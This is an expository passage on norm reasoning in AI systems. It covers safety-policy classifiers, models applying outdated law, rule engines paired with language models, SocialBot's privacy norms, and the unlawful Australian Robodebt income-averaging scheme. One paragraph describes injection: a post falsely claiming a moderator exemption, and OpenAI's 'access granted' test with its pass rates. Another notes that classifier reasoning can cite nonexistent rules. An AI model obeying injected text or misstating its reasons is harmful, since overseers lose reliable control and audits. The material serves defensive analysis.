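The scores in the first column are lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies, because the model received several policies together and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the labels under all of them were right. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%.

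OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the computing power used. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. This partly brings back the old problem of retraining, because the classifiers may need it if a new policy covers content they don't select.

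None of these tests measures whether the labels change when the policy changes. To test this in models that judge images, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes training a model under one policy and testing it under others with different categories. It points out that developers usually train and test these models, including Meta's Llama Guard, under a single policy.

### Old law in the model's memory

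OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, a method it introduced in December 2024 as *deliberative alignment*. The models then reason about the policies they have learned. Changing a policy therefore presumably requires more training, as it does for a Pac-Man agent trained on a rule checker's verdicts. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the cost of this training.

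Supplying the rules at run time avoids this problem, but it doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. The model may have learned the old rule from thousands of documents and the amendment from only a few, so it may still apply the old rule, whereas a Prolog program can't apply a rule that an engineer has deleted.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI services on 60 contract-law cases. The services were right 80% to 100% of the time on two groups of cases about settled principles. On ten cases about India's 2018 amendments to its Specific Relief Act and related developments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten cases are too few to rank the services, and these may have been harder for reasons other than the change in the law. However, the wrong answers tended to repeat reasoning that was correct before the amendments. *TW-LegalBench* (2026)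 describes an earlier study in which models also relied on outdated legal concepts after a legislature had enacted new provisions.

*NitiBench+* (2026) tests 33 models on Thai law using dated court decisions, some of which rest on law that has since changed. On the benchmark's scale, models lost 0.25 points where the law had been amended and 0.79 where it had been repealed. Searching current law recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, but only for models that used the search tool. The strongest models gained the most from having the current text, up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Further training on Thai or legal text usually helped little or not at all.

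These results favour supplying the law over training on it, at least for strong models. But *NitiBench+* finds that the penalty for supplying the wrong version grows as models improve, because better models base their answers more closely on the text they receive. An immigration service that used such a model would therefore still need to work out which version of the law applied to each application.

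### A verdict without an institutional fact

Suppose a gaming forum bans advertisements for cheating software, and someone posts "Never miss a shot again, message me for the link." A separate norm reasoner would first record that the post counts as an advertisement for cheating software, and then that it breaks the ban. gpt-oss-safeguard can label the post a violation without first recording that it counts as an advertisement.

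If the model wrongly labels the post as allowed, the developer can't tell from the label what went wrong. The model may not have classified the post as an advertisement, so the policy needs a better definition. Or it may have classified the post correctly but misapplied the ban, so the ban needs clearer wording. An investigator has the same problem with a car that reports only "visibility is clear".

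gpt-oss-safeguard can produce answers in a fixed format, so the developer could add a field for the missing fact, whether the post is an advertisement. But nothing in the model forces the label to follow from that field.

The written reasoning can fill part of the gap. It might state that the post is an advertisement because it offers a link to a cheat, and a moderator could check that claim. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) shows that people can sort the mistakes in such reasoning into errors of law, such as applying only part of a rule, and errors of fact, such as inventing a detail. Sorting them by hand took so long that the researchers used another language model to help evaluate 875 pieces of reasoning.

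However, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied. An auditor might therefore find a decision whose stated reasoning cites a rule that doesn't exist. Comparing the reasoning with the policy would reveal this.

Checking that a model quoted a rule correctly is easier than establishing that the rule determined the label. A developer can test whether it did by deleting the rule from the policy and submitting the post again. If the label stays the same, the rule was not necessary for it, and the label may instead reflect another rule or what the model learned in training about harmful content. A rule engine's derivation record already shows which rules produced the conclusion.

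A solver could also check the explanation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) examines whether the explanations public agencies give people are legally adequate. It describes systems in which a language model extracts legal claims from text and a solver checks whether they are consistent with the law and the facts. Such a check could show that an explanation would justify the decision, but not that the decision was made for that reason.

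The facts may also interfere with the rules, because the model receives both as text. For example, a post might claim that moderators have exempted it from the policy. A Prolog program would treat this claim only as data, but a language model might act on it. In one of OpenAI's tests, an instruction forbids the model to print "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user tries to make it print the phrase anyway. The larger safeguard model passed 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%, each less often than the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which the safeguard models are not intended, so the rates may differ when they classify posts.

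### Facts from the model, conclusions from an engine

To get the institutional fact back, a designer can have the language model report facts and leave the conclusion to a rule engine. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on the American rule against hearsay, among other tasks. Hearsay is a statement made out of court that someone offers as evidence that what it asserts is true. Slightly simplified, their rule for a statement *s*, an assertion *a* and a disputed issue *l* is

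out of court(*s*) ∧ asserts(*s*, *a*) ∧ offered on(*s*, *l*) ∧ proves by its truth(*s*, *l*) → hearsay(*s*).

A witness's testimony that Susan told her that Tom was in town is hearsay if it is offered to prove that he was. Evidence that Arthur spoke in English when he accused Mary of robbery is not hearsay if it is offered to prove that Arthur knew English. An earlier paper by Sadowski and Chudziak, *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025), works through a case in which a police officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The smile and nod are brute facts. The model has to decide whether they count as a statement, what the statement asserts and whether Martin made it out of court. The engine then applies the hearsay rule.

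Sadowski and Chudziak compared three methods on eleven language models, with 94 test cases for each task. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Task | Model gives a verdict after seeing examples | Model lists the facts and draws the conclusion | Model lists the facts, engine draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this evidence hearsay? | 73.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| Does a scientific text apply this method to this task? | 81.7% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
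| Does this statement follow from a clinical trial's entry criteria? | 70.8% | 54.5% | 74.4% |

The facts were not scored separately. But the engine applies its rule without error, so every wrong verdict in the last column comes from a wrong fact or from a rule that gives the wrong answer even when the facts are right.

On clinical trials, one of the facts the model outputs is whether the statement follows from the criteria, which is almost the whole question. The engine mostly turns that finding into the verdict, so the large gap there does not come from difficult rules. When the model had to give the verdict itself, the verdict must often have contradicted the model's own finding. This is good evidence that a developer can't rely on a label to follow from the facts listed beside it.

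The hearsay results are less favourable to the engine. Seven of the eleven models did better when they drew the conclusion themselves. The averages are still almost equal, because DeepSeek v3.2 did much worse without the engine and pulled that average down. The seven may have compensated for facts they had got wrong, or for cases that the formal rule handles badly. Doing so improves accuracy but makes the verdict harder to trace, because it no longer follows from the recorded facts and the rule.

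The method also fails when no rule settles the answer. On a test of diagnosing respiratory infections from symptoms, it scored 14.5%, while the models scored 97.9% after seeing a few examples. Several illnesses can produce the same symptoms, so a correct list of symptoms doesn't determine the diagnosis. Replacing a legal standard such as "careful and competent" with a fixed list of conditions may cause similar trouble.

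An engine helps most when a legal question takes several steps to answer. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 240 legal questions that each take two to four steps, some with a link missing from the chain of reasoning. Suppose a landlord may end a lease after a default, and unpaid rent counts as a default only after a written warning. If the story doesn't mention a warning, a model may still conclude that the landlord can end the lease.

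A model that received the relevant material as text answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, but only 75.8% of those with a missing link. When the model reported only basic facts and a solver applied the rules, accuracy was 98.8% overall (three wrong answers out of 240) and 99.2% on the questions with a missing link.

Li and colleagues also let the model report only facts that no rule produces, so it can't present the conclusion, or an intermediate step, as something the story stated. At an auction, it could report that someone raised a hand but not that they made a bid. In the original runs, this limit was only an instruction to the model, but Li and colleagues later replayed the answers with a program that enforced it.

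Results were mixed on another test, which asks whether a statement follows from a contract. DeepSeek answered 79.9% of the questions correctly on its own. Adding the solver, requiring two readings to agree, and checking each fact against the contract raised accuracy to 88.7% on the questions the system answered. But it withheld so many answers that it got only 70.9% of all questions right. The fact check blocked 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both readings had agreed, but also 51 correct answers. A model that misreads a clause once may misread it the same way again, and the solver then reaches a wrong conclusion by valid steps.

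### Who writes the formal rules

Tax law allows a cleaner comparison of the two halves. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code and 100 cases that ask how much someone owes. People have translated both into Prolog, and the Prolog engine solves every case correctly from these translations. If a model translated a new case for use with these rules, any errors would have to come from its translation.

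That translation must use the same vocabulary as the rules, which here consists of 61 types of event. Jurayj and colleagues therefore show the model five similar cases with their translations. With these examples, ordinary chat models consistently did better than models trained to reason at length, although the reasoning models did better without them.

A language model can also write the rules, which would save the work of translating each new law by hand. When OpenAI's o3 model wrote both the rules and the facts in Prolog, it got 75 of the 100 cases right, compared with 56 when it calculated the tax directly. GPT-5 did worse with Prolog, getting 53 cases right compared with 76 without it.

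*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on tax, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law. The best result on the hard tax cases was 44.4%. Many of the wrong programs gave a wrong answer without any error message. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Updating is easy when the model writes a new program from the current statute for every case. But two taxpayers with the same income could have their tax calculated under different readings of the same section. An auditor can inspect each program, but would have to check the law as well as the facts in every case.

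*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes a system that interprets a commercial contract once, stores the result as a graph of rules and uses it for every later bill. Its developers report 99.5% accuracy on their own tests and more than a year of use on over 150 agreements. A lawyer could check the stored rules once, and an amended contract would need only one new interpretation. An error in the stored rules would affect every bill until someone corrected it.

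### Norms stated in conversation

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a chat program that lets ordinary users add rules while it is running by talking to it. SocialBot answers questions about people's preferences and must respect their wishes about privacy. It uses an older kind of language-understanding software instead of a language model.

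When a user called Karli says that SocialBot may tell her husband about her prescriptions, SocialBot can store this as a *norm frame* with three main parts. The context is that she has a husband, the behaviour is revealing her prescriptions to him, and the evaluation is "optional". SocialBot also stores the time and keeps each person's norms separate. It keeps every old norm unchanged and uses all of Karli's statements to work out what she now permits.

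By default, sharing is forbidden. It becomes permissible if Karli has stated a permission that covers it, unless one of her prohibitions also applies and defeats the permission. This happens in two cases:

- The prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything that the permission covers. In this case, the order doesn't matter.

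| What Karli says first | What she says later | What SocialBot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical records | You may tell my husband about my prescriptions | Tell her husband about her prescriptions, but share nothing else |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Don't share my medical records | Share nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Don't tell my husband about my prescriptions | Share the records, except her prescriptions with her husband |
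| You may share my medical records | Don't upset my husband | Share the records unless doing so would upset her husband |

These rules favour privacy. Lawyers often hold that a later general law leaves an earlier special one in force. Under that principle, the children in the second row would keep their access, but SocialBot withdraws it. A legislature therefore could not assume that these rules would resolve conflicts between its statutes in the usual way.

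The planner (the part that chooses what to do) contains none of Karli's norms. When another user, Jan, asks what Karli likes, the preconditions of the plan for answering include that SocialBot knows something Karli likes and that Karli permits sharing it with Jan. If the first fails, SocialBot replies that it doesn't know, and if the second fails, it replies that it can't say. Karli can change what she permits without anyone editing this plan.

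That works partly because norms can only block or allow a plan. SocialBot treats "you must share this" as a permission, so it will answer her children's questions but will never contact them on its own. A duty to inform them would require a plan to contact them, just as the duty to return packaging required a plan in the marketplace.

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues, which they designed to cover every combination of norm conflict, preference and question. It responded correctly in all of them. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then permits sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks, SocialBot declines to answer.

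The result shows that the program carries out its rules correctly. It is weaker evidence about real conversations, because the dialogues involve only one kind of act, sharing a preference, and the software accepts only a limited range of English. Olson and colleagues are collecting conversations with real users for a later test.

SocialBot also needs the fact that juice is a drink, which it takes from a large store of general knowledge. Suppose Plato likes kombucha and permits sharing all his preferences except those about drinks. If the store doesn't classify kombucha as a drink, the permission covers it, so SocialBot will tell Socrates that Plato likes it. A language model would probably classify kombucha correctly, but it might misread Plato's sentence. Olson and colleagues did not test their rules with a language model.

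## Income averaging in Australia: data wrongly treated as a legal fact

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim back social security payments that it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt was an administrative system, not an agent that deliberates about goals and plans, but it belongs with the other cases because the fault lay in qualification, the step from data to legal fact. The program could start from an accurate record of someone's yearly pay and still produce a debt with no basis in law.

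The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income.

### From yearly pay to a fortnightly debt

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight (two weeks) to Centrelink, the government's payment service. The judge who approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, sets out what the system did with these reports:

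1. It took the pay that the tax office had on record for a period and divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period.
2. It compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a certain date.
4. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the difference, it assumed that they had earned the averaged amount in every fortnight.
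5. It calculated a debt on that assumption and sent a demand.

The government could then take the money from the person's tax refund or bank account, and could add a penalty.

A hypothetical casual worker earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. (All sums are in Australian dollars.) Her tax record shows one job that lasted all year and paid $13,000. Dividing by 26 gives $500 a fortnight, an amount she did not earn in any fortnight. To illustrate the effect on her benefit, this example uses a simplified, invented rule that pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

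| | Each fortnight with work | Each fortnight without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $150 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $400 | $400 |

If she reports all her income and claims benefit only when she has no work, she correctly receives 13 × $600 = $7,800. From the averaged figures, the system calculates that she was due only 13 × $400 = $5,200 and therefore has a debt of $2,600, which she does not actually owe.

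In the fortnights when she worked, averaging has the opposite effect and makes her look entitled to more than she was. The yearly total is correct, but an average matches the income in every fortnight only if that income never changes.

In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), an expert who reported to the Royal Commission explains that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are a clear example, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People with irregular work are also likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the government applied the assumption of steady earnings to many of the people for whom it was least reliable.

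### What the Act required

From July 2010, the income tests in Australia's Social Security Act applied to income calculated fortnight by fortnight. Under section 1223, a person who obtains a payment they were not entitled to owes a debt. To establish the casual worker's debt, the government therefore needed to know what she earned in each fortnight for which it had paid her.

Robodebt in effect used a counts-as rule without its context (C). It counted average pay (X) as income in each fortnight (Y), whoever the person was. The court's 2021 declarations supply the missing context. Under them, a decision to raise such a debt was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate, or other evidence for the assumption. For an office worker on a fixed salary, the average could be good evidence. Robodebt lacked the evidence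 it needed, but the law was clear enough. Nobody had to interpret a vague term, as they would to decide whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross.

Government lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the second settlement, reproduces the Royal Commission's account. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services stressed that the Act required actual fortnightly income and worried that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, a paper for two ministers reported the department's view that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

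In the other cases, the law changes and engineers have to find out what else must change with it. Here the law stayed the same, but officials changed what counted as income without the power to do so. If parliament had changed the income test from fortnightly to yearly, the tax office's figures would have been the right data, and there would have been no need to divide them.

A separate norm reasoner would not necessarily have prevented the error. An engineer could have encoded the Act correctly, with a rule that uses a person's income in each fortnight. But if the shared vocabulary had only one term for income, another program could have supplied the averaged $500, and the reasoner would have correctly derived a debt from a false income figure. An auditor could have traced the demand to a real section of the Act and a genuine tax record and still missed the error. Separate terms for "pay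 earned in this fortnight" and "average pay over a longer period" would have helped, because someone would have had to write a rule connecting them, and a lawyer could have read that rule.

The false fact could also lead to a second one. A penalty required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. In extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission's report describes internal legal advice on penalties. The advice seems to have assumed such a failure whenever averaging resulted in a debt. The casual worker reported her income correctly every fortnight, but on this reasoning she would have been treated as owing money and then as having broken the law, without any new evidence.

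### Who had to prove what

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt instead made recipients disprove debts that the government had not established. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people could need payslips several years old. Murphy notes that they often had great difficulty producing payslips, bank statements and statements from former employers.

When someone didn't reply, the system relied on the average. But the person might not have received or understood the letter, or might have thrown away the payslips. RoTRA, the advisor for autonomous cars, treats whatever the car doesn't report as false. Robodebt handled missing information similarly, but with worse consequences, because it treated an unanswered letter as support for its estimate.

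A programmer could write Robodebt's practice as a defeasible rule that a person was overpaid if their averaged pay is higher than the pay they reported, unless their payslips show otherwise. This conclusion stands until someone proves the exception, so by choosing the default, the programmer also chooses who bears the burden of proof. The support office in Bench-Capon and Gordon's example works similarly by waiting for relatives to appeal, but its default follows German law, which makes support the general duty. The Australian government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone.

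By 30 May 2017, Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government did not appeal to a court to settle the question, and it kept the system running. In November 2019, in the test case *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the government agreed to a declaration that the information before the decision-maker could not show that the person owed the alleged amount.

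### The people and the money

According to the court record, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The class action had about 648,000 members because it also included people whose debts the government had calculated from their own payslips.

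The government cancelled the averaged debts and promised to refund what it had collected. In November 2020 it also agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs, and the court approved this settlement in June 2021. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not had when they settled. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

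On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement and approved a second one. The government is to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million.

| Part of the 2026 settlement | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Compensation, including $35 million for the company that funded the litigation | $475 million |
| Administration of the payments | $60 million |
| Legal costs | $13.5 million |

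People who lost money to a debt based entirely on income averaging can take a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving loss. People from whom the government collected nothing can receive $1,000 if they show the claim harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment. About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the judgment. The administrators expect to make all the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

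No payment can repair some of the harm. The new settlement includes people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt claim materially contributed to that death. Beach writes that many documented deaths are connected to such claims.

### Degrees of belief

A designer might try to avoid Robodebt's error by letting the program record its doubts. The BDI agent of Criado and colleagues, which grades its beliefs from 0 to 1, calculates its certainty ρ about an institutional fact from two other certainties:

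ρ(institutional fact) = ρ(brute fact) × ρ(context).

For the casual worker, the brute fact is that her pay averages $500 a fortnight, the institutional fact is that her income in a given fortnight was $500, and the context is that she earned at a steady rate. The agent can be certain of the average because it comes from the tax record. If its certainty that she earned steadily is 0.3, its certainty that her income was $500 is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. A further rule that infers a failure to report from an overpayment could not raise that number. Multiplying assumes that the two certainties are independent, which the designer has to check.

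Criado's agent also treats whatever it doesn't know as uncertain rather than false, so an unanswered letter would leave its belief at 0.3 unless the designer added a rule for how to interpret a lack of reply.

Criado and colleagues tested their method in a simulated institution with ten constitutive norms. The agents observed their surroundings imprecisely and could directly observe each institutional fact only a quarter of the time. The researchers scored how well each agent judged which institutional facts held, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

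| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Relies only on observation | 0.23 |
| Reasons with the norms, and prefers its inference to what it already believes | 0.49 |
| Reasons with the norms, and prefers what it already believes | 0.59 |

In the simulation, constitutive norms helped most when the agent used them to fill gaps in its observations. Robodebt instead replaced the income people had reported with an inference. The comparison is imperfect, because people can misreport their income and the simulated agents had no reason to mislead one another.

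Before it can act, such an agent needs a threshold above which it treats a belief as true. Criado and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave each type of agent its best score. These were 0.4 for the agent that prefers its inferences and 0.45 for the one that prefers its existing beliefs. If these thresholds were probabilities, both agents would accept some beliefs that were more likely false than true. This is harmless in a simulation, but a civil court requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires much more.

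Raising the threshold to 0.5 would not make it a legal standard of proof. Criado and colleagues' score weights accepting a false fact and missing a true one equally, but the law often treats these errors differently. Criminal courts, for example, accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. An agency that tried only to maximize its score might demand money from one person who owed nothing to catch one more who did.

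A degree of belief may also rest on facts about a group. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people with a certain kind of mismatch in their records had been overpaid. A program could assign a degree of belief of 0.6 to the claim that any one of them had been overpaid, which is over the threshold. It would then send demands to all 1,000, including the 400 who owed nothing. More data of the same kind could make the 60% figure more precise without showing who the 400 were. Under the 2021 declarations, the evidence needed is about how the particular person earned their income, such as a payslip.

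Knowing for certain that someone was overpaid doesn't establish how much they owe. If the casual worker had forgotten to report one fortnight's pay, she would owe $450 under the invented rule ($600 minus $150). The averaged figures would give $2,800, or $200 for each of the 14 fortnights in which she received the full benefit. The *Amato* declaration refers to a debt "in the amount of the alleged debt", so the evidence has to support the amount as well as the existence of a debt.

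Degrees of belief are better suited to choosing which records an official should check first. A wrong number then wastes some of the official's time, but the person concerned doesn't lose any money.

### Who may recognise a debt

Better evidence would still leave a problem of authority. Boella and van der Torre argue that many institutional facts arise only when an authorised person recognises them. A program that predicted every verdict correctly would still lack the institutional power to convict anybody, because a defendant becomes guilty in law only when a court says so.

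Debts are a less clear case than verdicts. Section 1223 links a debt to receiving a payment without entitlement, so a person could perhaps owe money before anyone noticed. The government relied on this idea in the class action, arguing that some recipients really had been overpaid and that it could keep their money even though its original decisions were invalid. The parties settled, so the court never decided the point. But even if a debt can exist unnoticed, the government needs a valid decision before it can properly demand payment, and making that decision is an exercise of power.

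A legislature can delegate the power to a machine by providing that a program's output counts as an official's decision. The output then creates the institutional fact, as a registrar's words do at a wedding, instead of reporting it. Boella and van der Torre's argument therefore allows automated decisions if a rule authorises them, but a programmer can't supply that authority by improving a classifier.

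Authority alone would not have made Robodebt lawful, because the court's declarations were based on the lack of evidence. They would apply equally if an official had read each averaged figure and signed each letter by hand. Conversely, a program with a full set of payslips but no delegated power could calculate the correct sum, but the result would be only a calculation until somebody with authority adopted it.

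A norm reasoner should therefore check evidence and authority separately. In a language such as eFLINT, an engineer could declare "determine a debt" as an act that only certain officials can perform, and only when the record contains evidence for each fortnight. The trace would then record the rule, the data, the official and the source of the official's power. It would also show when nobody had the power to make a decision, which a trace of rules and data alone could miss.

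### Provisional findings

A defender of automation could reply that a system need not make the final decision. It could record a "possible overpayment", a status separate from "debt". The only rule attached to this status would allow the agency to make enquiries. An official would later confirm or drop the finding. In the terms of the AGILE project on Dutch immigration law, the averaged figure would be an indicator.

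The class action offers some support for this. About 202,000 of its members had final debts based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. They argued that the unlawful system had tainted these debts too, but Murphy thought they would probably lose at trial. For these people, a mismatch in the tax data had led the government to real evidence, which it then used to calculate the debt.

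Even Robodebt gave people chances to object. Its first letter invited corrections, and the later demand mentioned the right to a review. If the person didn't answer, the finding became final, and the agency could collect the debt without anyone having obtained a payslip. A provisional finding must therefore stay provisional when nobody answers, and the agency must not collect money based on it.

Reviewing decisions also has to include reviewing the rule behind them. The tribunal rejected averaging about 29 times while the system continued to use it on everyone else. If the system had linked each demand to the counts-as rule that produced it, then after the first rejection an engineer could have listed all the other demands that depended on averaging. Someone in the government would still have had to decide whether to accept the tribunal's view or appeal, but the software could have suspended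 the affected demands in the meantime.

Gathering evidence costs money, which may be why the government left it to recipients. According to extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, officials had already reviewed about 20,000 files with mismatched data for each of the earlier years. Robodebt produced claims against more than 20 times as many people in just over four years. The government expected its package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. Having staff obtain payslips for every case would presumably have used up much of that saving.

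A provisional finding can also do harm before anyone confirms it. The Royal Commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), says "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". A letter about a possible overpayment may frighten someone who owes nothing, however carefully the agency words it. An agency could reduce this harm by first asking the employer for the fortnightly pay records, and writing to the recipient only if they still showed a difference.
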